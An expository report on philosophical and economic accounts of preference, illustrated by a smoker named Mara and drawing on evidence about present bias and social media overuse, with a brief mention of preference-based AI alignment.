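# Classifying human preferences as short- or long-term, individual or collective, selfish or unselfish

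## What a preference is and what the three distinctions ask

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. The holder may be a single person, such as someone who would rather have tea than coffee, or a group, such as a town council that favours a new library over a new car park. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy and how they vote, and according to one family of ethical theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. In everyday speech, people distinguish short-sighted from far-sighted wishes, what "I" want from what "we" want, and selfish from unselfish motives. The first distinction concerns when the wanted outcome falls, the second who holds the preference, and the third for whose sake the holder wants the outcome.

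### Preferences, choices, feelings and judgments

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four uses of "prefer" and "preference". A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys the beef more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it better, in some respect or overall. An employer who gives preference to minority applicants improves their chances of a job, whatever the employer thinks of them. A waiter who asks whether a customer would prefer soup or salad is only asking which to bring. Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that economists mostly mean a total ranking, an overall judgment that takes in everything the person considers relevant. In one of Hausman's examples, Margaret Thatcher might object to state health care on ideological grounds yet favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. These are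 partial rankings, which she has to weigh against each other to reach a total one. In this report, "preference" without qualification means a total ranking.

A preference compares two things, whereas a want seems to concern only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes an old way of defining "good" as "better than its negation", and wants can be defined as preferences in the same way. To want rain is to prefer rain to no rain. This definition doesn't specify how the person ranks rain against everything else they want.

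People's choices don't show what they prefer unless we also know what they believe. This is a problem for revealed preference theory, which equates preferences with choices and grew out of a similar proposal that the economist Paul Samuelson made in 1938, hoping to rid economics of talk about minds. Suppose Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he likes it best, and Tony because he wrongly believes that his own favourite, Pizza Vesuvio, is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, borrows this case from Francesco Guala and adds that people rank many outcomes nobody offers them, such as which party controls the Senate. The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies on behalf of revealed preference that Tony was choosing only among the restaurants he believed were open. Even if this is right,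 an observer must know what Tony believed to know which options he was choosing from.

How closely preferences depend on feelings is more disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes a view of this sort, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action and requires no particular feeling. On a rival account, to want something is to be disposed to be pleased when it seems to have happened. This account better explains wants that nobody can act on, such as the wish that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. On either account, someone can want new skates for months without longing for them the whole time.

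A judgment of value is also different from a preference. "The library is better than the car park" is a claim about a library and a car park, and it may be wrong even if the whole council prefers the library. People can also judge that attending a school meeting would be good without wanting to go. Rats plainly want to get away from cats but have no concept of goodness. This is a problem for the view, held by some philosophers, perhaps beginning with Socrates, that wanting a thing is the same as thinking it good.

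### Preference and well-being

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists have often equated it with getting what one prefers, and equating the two causes the most confusion in discussions of selfishness. Hausman gives the counterexample of a voter, Abigail, who can without contradiction prefer a Republican Senate while being rightly convinced that a Democratic one would be better for her.

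Whether satisfying a person's preferences is part of their well-being depends on the theory of well-being. One theory defines well-being as material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, and another as a state of mind such as happiness. Only a third defines it as having one's wishes satisfied, and that theory faces what philosophers call the scope problem. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, retells Derek Parfit's case of a traveller who meets a sick stranger on a train, wants the stranger to be cured, and never hears of the stranger again. If the cure works, the traveller's desire is satisfied, but hardly anyone thinks the traveller's own life has gone better. Self-sacrifice is an even harder case, because the theory in its simple form implies that a person who most wants to give away a fortune, and does so, has sacrificed nothing.

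Barrett wants to save the theory by counting only what people want for their own sake. Others filter preferences differently, or replace actual preferences with those the person would have after calm, well-informed reflection. On all of these views, satisfying a person's actual preferences doesn't always make them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, drawing on Amartya Sen, argues that people choose on the basis of all sorts of concerns, including justice, tradition and other people, so a notion of preference broad enough to explain choice is too broad to measure welfare.

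### What a utility function represents

Suppose Jill prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to no ice cream. Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes her writing her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function. From worst to best, Jill's three options could get 0, 5 and 8, or 1, 2 and 300, because the numbers represent only the order. Utility in this sense marks an option's place on her list; it is not a kind of pleasure or something Jill pursues.

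Jill's preferences must meet two conditions before they can form a ranked list. She must be able to compare every pair of options (completeness), and if she ranks chocolate above vanilla and vanilla above getting nothing, she must rank chocolate above getting nothing (transitivity). If she preferred getting nothing to getting chocolate, her ranking would run in a circle and no set of numbers could represent it. Real people break both conditions fairly often, and most economists regard them as a simplification.

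The gaps between the numbers become meaningful once Jill also ranks gambles. Arbital's *Utility function* uses the values 0 for nothing, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate to calculate a gamble's expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. An even chance of chocolate or nothing comes to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, so Jill prefers vanilla for certain, which is worth 5. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 5.6 and she takes it. She is indifferent at 62.5%, because 0.625 × 8 = 5, and one could discover her number for vanilla by finding that point. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, and that ratio now reflects how strongly Jill prefers things.

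Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of her choices. Squaring them keeps the order but makes the even gamble worth 32 and the vanilla 25, so the new values of 0, 25 and 64 describe someone more willing to take risks. Because Jill's 8 could as easily be a 16, her numbers don't show whether she wants chocolate more than her brother does, which makes it hard to add up the preferences of several people.

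The formal conditions for a utility function also don't restrict what a person ranks highly or why. A man who reliably sought out his own pain could satisfy all of them. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics therefore needs no explicit definition of preference of the kind Hausman offers. That may be right for predicting the demand for ice cream, but not for sorting preferences by their time, holder and beneficiary, because that sorting depends on what people prefer and why.

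### Ultimate and instrumental desires

People want many things only because they want something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best one, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental, because the person has it in the belief that satisfying it will lead to something else they want. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Some desires must be ultimate, because otherwise every desire would depend on another, in a circle or without end. An instrumental desire can end when the belief behind it changes. If the person learns that the bar has shut, they stop wanting to go to Main Street but still want an espresso.

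A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. A father may want his child to do well as an end in itself, and also because he sleeps badly when the child is in trouble. A third kind of desire is easy to mistake for wanting a means to an end. A man woken by a drunk may want to say nothing because he wants to be tolerant, and saying nothing is a way of being tolerant. Philosophers call this a realizer desire, since saying nothing is an instance of his goal, not a step towards it.

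The answer to each of the three questions depends on which desire one asks about. A woman who saves money this month wants to save now, but she also wants the retirement it will help fund in thirty years. A singer who wants the choir to win a competition may share that aim with the choir or may want the win to further a solo career. A nephew who visits a sick aunt may do so because he is fond of her or because he hopes to inherit her house.

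### The three questions

Barrett's account of desire lets us state the three questions exactly. Philosophers usually describe a desire as a relation among three things: an agent *A* desires an outcome *x* with strength *s*. Barrett adds a fourth, the target *t*, which is the person or thing for whose sake the agent wants the outcome, and writes the relation as D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*). Jill's gambles measured strength. The agent, outcome and target correspond to the three questions.

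Whether a preference is short- or long-term depends on when its outcome, *x*, would occur, not on when the person wants it. A man who has looked forward for ten years to a drink tonight has a short-term preference. This distinction is also separate from discounting, which is the habit of giving a later benefit less weight because it is later.

A preference is individual or collective depending on whether its holder, *A*, is a person or a group. This does not depend on who will feel the effects, since one person can have wishes about a whole country.

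Whether a preference is selfish or unselfish depends on the holder's motive, that is, on *t*, the one for whose sake the holder wants it. A mother bear that defends her cubs does them good, and some writers call that altruism in a broad sense of the word. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, calling it that does not imply that she acts for the cubs' sake.

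The target is the contentious one of the four places in Barrett's scheme. Barrett imagines a woman in line for an award who accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. Whether or not she is right, he wants the same outcome, perhaps equally strongly. A sceptic could say that the only difference is in what he ultimately desires, either his own pride as a parent or her happiness, and that her winning is a means to it. Barrett answers with the example of a friend's child in danger. One can want the child to be safe as an end in itself, and still want it for the child's sake, for the parent's, or for no one's in particular. The example relies on intuition, and a determined sceptic will look for some further end that the child's safety serves in each version. To sort preferences, it is enough that people differ in this way, whatever the explanation.

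How we classify preferences matters for predicting behaviour, judging welfare and designing institutions. If a donor gives in order to be praised, we should expect the gifts to stop when the praise does, but not if the donor ultimately wants the recipients fed. An economist who counts every satisfied preference as a gain to its holder will conclude that the traveller on the train benefits from the stranger's recovery. If all ultimate desires are self-interested, as philosophers called egoists maintain, a law can encourage public-spirited conduct only by giving people a selfish reason for it. John Stuart Mill, who was an egoist of this kind, favoured manipulating people's motives for that reason.

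Guardians, trustees and elected representatives must also decide which of other people's preferences to pursue. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, face the same difficulty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the dominant approach as satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They object that preferences shift over time and between contexts, and that a combined total may not track anyone's welfare. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

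### Mara's six wants

Mara smokes, has a son at school, and owns a small wood together with two neighbours. She wants

- (a) a cigarette now;
- (b) to have quit by next year;
- (c) her son to finish school;
- (d) to be the one who pays for it;
- (e) a higher tobacco tax, which she votes for;
- (f) the wood to stand after her death.

By common sense, Mara's desire for a cigarette is clearly short-term, her own, and for her own sake. Her desire for her son's schooling is almost as easy to classify, since the schooling is some way off and most people would assume she wants it for him. Her desire to quit smoking does not strictly conflict with her desire for a cigarette, though it looks like its long-term opposite. She can smoke today and still quit by next year, and she can reason the same way tomorrow.

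Mara's wish to pay for her son's school is harder to classify. She doesn't only want him to finish, because a scholarship would not suit her just as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, Stich and colleagues considered a very similar wish, to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, and concluded that the line between self-interest and altruism is somewhat vague. Mara's wish might also be a realizer desire, if paying is, for her, part of being a good mother.

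With the tax, common sense doesn't settle even whose preference it is. Mara has a view and casts a vote, but the electorate decides. She may support the tax for her own sake, because she expects higher prices to help her quit, or for the sake of other people's children. As a smoker, she will pay it herself in the meantime.

Mara's preference about the wood is hard to classify on all three distinctions. The outcome would begin after her death, so the preference is about as long-term as one can be, and for the same reason it is doubtful that the outcome can benefit her. Barrett allows either answer but is inclined to think it cannot, because by then she no longer has the desire. Her neighbours may want the same thing, and it is unclear whether that makes three preferences or one. Mara may also want the trees to be there without wanting it for anyone's sake, just as people want great works of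 art to survive without thinking of anyone who will see them.

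## Sorting preferences into short-term and long-term

People call preferences short-term for four different reasons, and some may apply to Mara's wish for a cigarette while others don't. Her wish seemed easy to classify as short-term because she wants the cigarette now.

### Four senses of "short-term"

A preference is *near* if its outcome would come soon. The three-way classification uses "short-term" in this sense. A preference is *passing* if the person will soon stop having it. It is *impatient* if the person has it only because they give later outcomes much less weight than earlier ones. It is *disowned* if the person would, on reflection, rather not have it.

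On a bad evening, Mara's wish for a cigarette is short-term in all four senses. She wants to smoke within minutes, and the craving will fade within the hour. She wouldn't smoke if she cared about her lungs at seventy as much as she cares about the next ten minutes, and she wishes she didn't want to smoke at all.

But suppose Mara has wanted a cigarette after every meal for twenty years. Each cigarette is near in time, but the preference is long-standing. Or suppose she cares a great deal about her health in old age, and smokes because one more cigarette will make no noticeable difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a similar puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Each week he may turn it up by one of a thousand steps, each too small to feel, and collect $10,000, but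 he can never turn it back down. Each step looks worth taking, but together they leave him in agony that he wouldn't accept for any amount of money. This can happen even if he gives next year the same weight as today, so a person can ruin their own future without being impatient. Finally, Mara may have weighed the pleasure against the risk and decided that smoking suits her. She then still wants something near in time, but she doesn't disown the preference.

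Her wish to have quit by next year can be just as mixed. The outcome is distant, but the wish itself is brief if she resolves to quit every New Year's Eve and gives up the idea by the next morning. She might even disown the wish if she wants to quit only because her colleagues look down on smokers and she thinks it weak to care about their opinion.

How long a preference lasts depends partly on what kind it is. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) arranges preferences in layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and commitments tied to a person's identity, to abstract values such as security and benevolence. Hunger and arousal can change what someone wants within minutes, whereas values tend to persist. But a lasting value can produce a short-term preference. For example, someone who has prized honesty since childhood may want to admit a mistake right away.

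Someone who disowns a preference has a preference about that preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call this a meta-preference in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and give the example of people with racist instincts who wish they didn't have them. Such instincts can last a lifetime, so a disowned preference need not be short-term in any other sense.

Most research on short-term preferences concerns impatience, and especially a kind of impatience that makes people change their minds.

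### Discounting and changes of mind

Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, the weight that a person gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. In the standard model, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson, the person applies the same factor, δ, for every period of waiting. A benefit with value *u* on arrival is then worth

δᵗ × *u*

when it is still *t* periods away. This is exponential discounting. Suppose that a dollar on arrival has a value of 1, and that someone's δ is 0.9 per day. They would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 99 to them. They would also take $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31 days, because pushing both dates back by 30 days multiplies both values by 0.9³⁰ and leaves their order as it was. This person is wildly impatient, and gives a benefit a month away about 4% of its full weight. But they never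 change their mind as the dates approach.

People and other animals often do change their minds. Psychologists fit their choices better with a hyperbolic formula,

*u* / (1 + *kt*),

where a larger *k* means more impatience. If *k* is 0.2 per day, waiting from today until tomorrow costs a sixth of a benefit's value, while waiting from day 30 to day 31 costs less than 3%. Now $110 tomorrow is worth about 92, so the person prefers $100 today. Seen from a month away, though, the later sum is worth 15.3 and the earlier one 14.3, so the person plans to wait. As the dates approach, the two values rise at different speeds. They meet at 50 when the $100 is five days off, and after that the person prefers the $100.

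Economists more often use a simpler formula that David Laibson made popular in 1997, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, call it the most widely used description of present bias. A benefit now counts in full, and a benefit *t* periods away counts as

β × δᵗ × *u*.

The factor δ works as before, and β applies one extra discount to everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is less than 1, the person has a present bias.

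If β = 0.7 and δ = 1, a person values any future benefit at 70% of what it would be worth now, however long the delay. They prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $77 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $77 to them now and the second $70. They therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, but thirty days later they take the smaller one, although neither sum has changed and they have learned nothing new.

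With δ = 1, this person chooses the earlier sum only if the later one is less than 1/β times as large. For them to wait, the later sum must be at least 43% larger if β = 0.7, but only 11% larger if β = 0.9.

The same arithmetic explains how Mara can want a cigarette now and also sincerely want to have quit by next year. Suppose that a cigarette gives her 10 units of pleasure at once and does 12 units of harm later. Today she compares 10 with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, and smokes. When she thinks about tomorrow's cigarette, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so she compares 0.7 × 10 = 7 with 8.4 and decides not to have it. But when tomorrow comes, the pleasure is immediate again, so she smokes, and the same thing happens every day until next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a saver who always intends to put money aside for retirement but, each time the moment comes,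 buys one more trivial indulgence first.

Economists call Mara naive if she believes each evening that tomorrow will be different, and sophisticated if she knows that it won't. If she is sophisticated, she has a reason to restrict her own future choices, for instance by giving her cigarettes to a neighbour.

### The planner and the doer

One explanation of these reversals is that a person contains two kinds of decision-maker. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model, a planner cares about the person's whole life, while a series of doers each care only about the present moment. The doer controls what the person does. The planner can influence the doer by making temptation less enjoyable, as guilt does, or can put the tempting option out of reach.

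Other models have only one self. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for example, proposed in 2001 that people have preferences about menus as well as meals. A dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves salad and chips, even though he would order the salad in both, because in the second he would spend the evening resisting the chips. He has one consistent ranking, in which temptation makes a menu worse. On the planner-doer account, Mara has two rankings, and calling either one her total ranking means siding with the planner or the doer.

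In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explicitly treat the preferences of the planner, the forward-looking self, as the person's actual ones. There are some reasons to agree. In the example with β = 0.7, the person prefers the $110 on thirty days and the $100 on only one. People also tend to regret giving in and rarely regret holding out. The planner's preferences also fit better with what the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls a person's large-scale, ongoing concerns.

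But the planner has the easier job, since it is not hard to give up a cigarette one doesn't yet want. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A father who plans every evening to catch up on work, but plays with his children instead, may have better judgment when he drops the plan than when he makes it. The formulas can't show which point of view is mistaken, because β measures only how far the two differ. Whether passing wants should count when many people's preferences are added up is a separate question.

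### Measuring present bias with money

The oldest way to measure present bias is to offer people choices between sums of money paid on different dates. An experimenter finds the sum today that a person considers as good as $50 in one month, and then the sum in one month that they consider as good as $50 in two months. An exponential discounter names the same sum both times. Someone with a present bias names a smaller sum for today, because they will give up more to avoid a wait that starts now. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) cites two studies of this kind, in which roughly 45% to 47% of people gave inconsistent answers. Of those people, 60% in one study and 80% in the other showed a present bias.

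These choices are hard to interpret. A person may take the money today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later, or because collecting it later is a nuisance. The usual calculation also assumes that $50 is worth 1.25 times as much to a person as $40. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, someone who is indifferent between $40 now and $50 later may discount the future much less than the 20% that the calculation implies. Andreoni and Sprenger set out to solve this mathematical problem in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*.

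Their remedy, the convex time budget, lets people divide a sum between two dates instead of choosing one. In the version that Augenblick and colleagues used, students could take $20 at the later date or trade some of it for money at the earlier date, at prices from 99 cents to $1.43 per earlier dollar. People's responses to the price show how quickly extra dollars lose value for them. Their responses to the length of the wait give δ, and β comes from comparing how they divide the money when the earlier date is today with how they divide it when it is not.

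Present bias over money nearly disappears when measured by this method. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.974 for 75 students, or 0.988 using only the three-week waits. Imai and colleagues gathered 220 estimates from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. About 77% of the estimates were below 1, and the average was about 0.95 after adjusting for studies that contributed several estimates. The same calculation for money alone gave 0.976, which they could not reliably distinguish from 1.

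One possible reason is that the money wasn't immediate enough. Many experimenters paid the "immediate" sum some hours after the session so that early and late payments would be equally convenient. *How Soon is Now?*, a study of 494 people in Kenya, tested whether these delays had hidden present bias by varying whether participants received same-day payments straight after the session or at the close of business. Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid by the end of the session than in those that paid later the same day, which supports this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, however, because Augenblick and colleagues handed out cash in the laboratory and still found very little present bias.

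A more basic objection is that choices over money don't show whether people prefer to consume early, because they needn't spend money when they receive it. Suppose someone wants an expensive dinner tonight and can choose between $100 today and $110 in a month. If their credit card charges 2% a month, they should take the $110, put a $100 dinner on the card, and pay back $102, which leaves them $8. Someone who owes money at 15% a month should take the $100 and pay off part of the debt, however patient they are. In both cases, the best choice depends on the interest rate, not on how much the person minds waiting.

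Most people probably don't reason this way in a laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues mention an experiment in which fully explaining the argument to participants had only a small effect on their choices. People's answers about sums of money paid on different dates also predict how much they save and how much education they get, so these answers must measure something. But they are at best an indirect measure of what the formulas describe, the timing of pleasures and pains.

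### Measuring present bias with tedious work

Augenblick and colleagues therefore also asked their participants to schedule unpleasant work, which, unlike money, people can't borrow or save. They recruited 102 students at Berkeley for seven weeks and based their main results on 80 of them. The students transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. Everyone who finished all the work received $100 in the last week, whatever schedule they had chosen, so their choices affected when they worked but not how much they were paid.

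In the first week, each student divided tasks between the second and third weeks. A student who put all the work in the second week had 50 tasks to do. Each task done in the second week reduced the third week's work by between half a task and one and a half tasks, depending on the exchange rate. In the second week, the students made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then drew one decision at random and held the student to it.

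In advance, the students assigned themselves an average of 26.6 tasks for the second week. When the day arrived, they cut this by about 9%, to 24.1. The corresponding β is 0.888, while δ is almost exactly 1. They treated two future weeks alike and wanted less work only when it was due that day.

The students' present bias over work was almost uncorrelated with their present bias over money (−0.05), which suggests that present bias is not a fixed trait. A test that asked them to choose between sums of money paid on different dates would therefore have been useless for identifying those who put off their work.

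In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues let the students bind themselves by choosing whether the decision that counted would probably be the one made in advance (with a 90% chance) or the one made on the day. When commitment was free, 59% chose it, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. When it cost 25 cents, 91% preferred flexibility. But the students who chose commitment were those with something to gain from it, a pattern that coin tosses wouldn't produce. When deciding on the day, they had earlier cut their work by 3.6 tasks on average, and the others by only 0.9.

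Present bias isn't the only reason people put off work. Someone may plan to work hard next Tuesday because they expect to have more free time by then, and cut back when Tuesday turns out like any other day. An experiment by Gibson and coauthors separated the two explanations by giving people information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the sole cause and were consistent with this kind of optimism. Such optimism would also explain why so few people pay to commit themselves in advance. For example, if Mara expects quitting to be easy next month, she sees no reason to give her cigarettes away.

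Such experiments may also underestimate present bias. When experimenters carry out only one of many decisions, drawn at random, each decision probably won't take effect, so the temptation is never both immediate and certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers schedule thirty to fifty minutes of tasks and found far greater present bias in a decision that was certain to take effect.

Imai and colleagues put the average β for work between 0.88 and 0.91, based on only nine studies. Less precise studies reported more present bias, which suggests that researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Two methods of correcting for this give a β of 0.90 and 0.93. A third, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, gives 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

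### The same pattern without any delay

The older evidence for hyperbolic discounting is that people demand a great deal for a short wait and relatively little more for a long one. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024; journal version 2025) tested whether this pattern has anything to do with time.

They gave 500 people two sets of problems in random order. One set had the usual questions, such as how much money today is as good as $50 in 12 months, with waits from a week to seven years. The other set, which they called mirrors, had no waits. Participants had to value "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4%, and any money they won arrived immediately. A mirror has a correct answer: $50 shrunk once is $48, and shrunk 12 times it is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64. Impatience is irrelevant, and anyone who gives a different answer forgoes money.

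Participants' answers followed nearly the same pattern in both sets. With real delays, the impatience implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra 12 shrinkings, 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror answers, they recovered the true δ of 0.96 and a β of 0.85. That β can't reflect present bias, because the mirrors involved no delays, yet researchers would normally read it as strong present bias.

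The likely cause is that people find repeated discounting hard and don't adjust their answers enough. Suppose someone values $50 at $42 after it shrinks once, which is too low, and at $34 after it shrinks 12 times, which is too high. They have acted as if the amount shrank by 16% when it shrank once, but by about 3% each time when it shrank 12 times. Answers that err towards the middle are enough to produce high impatience over short waits and low impatience over long ones.

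A person's answers in the mirrors also predicted their answers about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34 for matching problems. That is a strong correlation by the standards of this research, and a preference for early rewards can't explain it.

Enke and colleagues looked for the same errors in two other ways. They asked 645 people how sure they were that their answers reflected what the delayed money was worth to them, and repeated some questions to see whether the answers changed. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers and gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated questions. In answers with neither doubt nor inconsistency, impatience fell only about a tenth as much as in the rest. When the researchers made the questions harder for another 302 people, for example by writing $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" and allowing 25 seconds, the pattern became stronger.

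The sums in the delay problems were hypothetical, which might have made people careless. But doubt and inconsistency were again associated with the hyperbolic pattern when Enke and colleagues ran a version with 500 people, using real vouchers for food deliveries and waits of up to a year.

They did find some present bias that confusion doesn't explain. To isolate it, they compared waits of the same length that began at different times, such as a six-month wait starting today and one starting in six months. People were more impatient when the wait began today, by 3 to 4 percentage points a year. The mirrors showed the opposite pattern, and people who doubted their answers were no more prone to present bias than people who didn't. The effect was much smaller than the one researchers usually infer from the shape of the curve.

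Present bias therefore appears to be a real but modest effect. The hyperbolic curve over money is no longer good evidence for it, since most of the curve seems to come from difficult sums. Changes of mind about the same choice are better evidence, and the work experiment measured those directly, always with one week between the two dates. Enke and colleagues suspect that complexity also distorts choices about work, but they didn't test this.

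If β is about 0.9 rather than 0.7, the explanation of Mara's smoking no longer works. She would compare 10 units of pleasure with 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 units of harm, and not smoke. A β measured on Greek transcription may not apply to nicotine. But if her bias is that mild, something else must be helping to keep her smoking. The most obvious candidate is habit, since each cigarette she smokes today increases her desire to smoke tomorrow.

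### What people's use of digital media shows

Social media companies have detailed records of what people do but much less information about what they want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a company to the host of a party. A guest eats almost a whole bowl of crisps, so the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

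Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self is interested, each post or video is worth *v* to it, and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the considered self remains interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability *p*, whether or not the considered self has had enough. The user therefore goes through an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items while interested, and a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items afterwards, which bring no benefit and still cost time. The considered self's expected gain from a visit is

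(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If this is negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75, and that the company gradually makes its content more "moreish", which raises *p*:

| Chance of an impulsive next item (*p*) | Average items per visit | Average gain to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
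| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Use rises steadily while the gain falls, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only how moreish its content is, the version people use most does them no good. This can happen even if the company has the best intentions, because the problem comes from treating use as a measure of what people want. The company also cannot detect the problem from the length of visits. Better content that raised *q* to 0.875, with no impulsive viewing, would also produce visits of eight items, but the gain would be 8 instead of 0.

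The result depends on judging the user's welfare by the considered self's preferences, as the model does from the start. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow that moreish content can be more valuable to the considered self, in which case some increase in *p* makes the user better off. How often either happens is an empirical question.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the others, because using less for a while had made them want to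 use less.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits on their phone use, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and their phone use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. This is much stronger demand for commitment than Augenblick and colleagues found, perhaps because people are more familiar with overusing their phones than with transcribing Greek.

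Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model of habit and self-control, and estimated that people would spend 48 minutes a day (31%) less on social media if they had no self-control problems. The figure depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting their limits. The effect also varied widely between people. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The researchers' original article, *Digital Addiction* (2022), reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so some of the 42% may have had problems they didn't recognize.

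Cutting back made people only slightly happier, if at all. The group that received payments reported a small improvement in overall well-being, about 25–40% of the improvement from psychological treatments such as self-help or group training. Most of it came from better concentration, and the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. The reductions lasted at most six weeks, so larger benefits may not have had time to appear. The 48 minutes are excessive when judged by the plans people make the day before, but people's reports of how they feel so far support those plans only weakly.

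## Telling a person's preference from a group's

Mara's wish for a higher tobacco tax is an individual preference, even though only the electorate can bring the tax about. She could want it even if nobody else did, and still want it after losing the vote. A group can also have a preference about an individual, as when a school's governors want a particular pupil to leave.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow used notation that separates who holds a preference from what the preference is about. He wrote *R*ᵢ for the ranking of an individual *i*, and *R*, with no subscript, for the ranking of society as a whole. Both rank what Arrow called social states, which are complete descriptions of who owns what, who does how much work, and what the community does together, including "the erection of statues to famous men". Even someone who cares only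 about their own wages has a ranking of whole social states, in which other people's circumstances make no difference. Arrow gave society a ranking only provisionally, because he wanted to find out whether one could be constructed from its members' rankings.

### Two rankings in one person

Several writers have thought that one person can rank the same outcomes in two ways, once as a private individual and once as a member of society. This complicates the idea of an individual's preference even before we ask what a group's preference might be.

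Arrow distinguished a person's tastes from their values. Tastes rank social states by what the person directly consumes in each. Values add the person's general standards, such as a belief in equality. These standards need not be noble, and snobs might rank societies by how far above their neighbours they would be in each. Arrow admitted that the line is blurred, since people enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn in much the same way as their own. But the market responds only to tastes, because nobody pays for the neighbour's lawn. Values in this sense include all of a person's desires, so they form a total ranking, and tastes are one partial ranking that goes into it. Mara may oppose the tax if she considers only her tastes, because it makes her cigarettes more expensive, but she favours it when she considers everything.

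John Harsanyi, also an economist, made the distinction differently in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He called the preferences people actually have, including those that come from affection for others, their subjective preferences. Their ethical preferences are those they have when they make themselves think impartially, perhaps only rarely. Harsanyi proposed that people find these by imagining they had an equal chance of being anyone in society.

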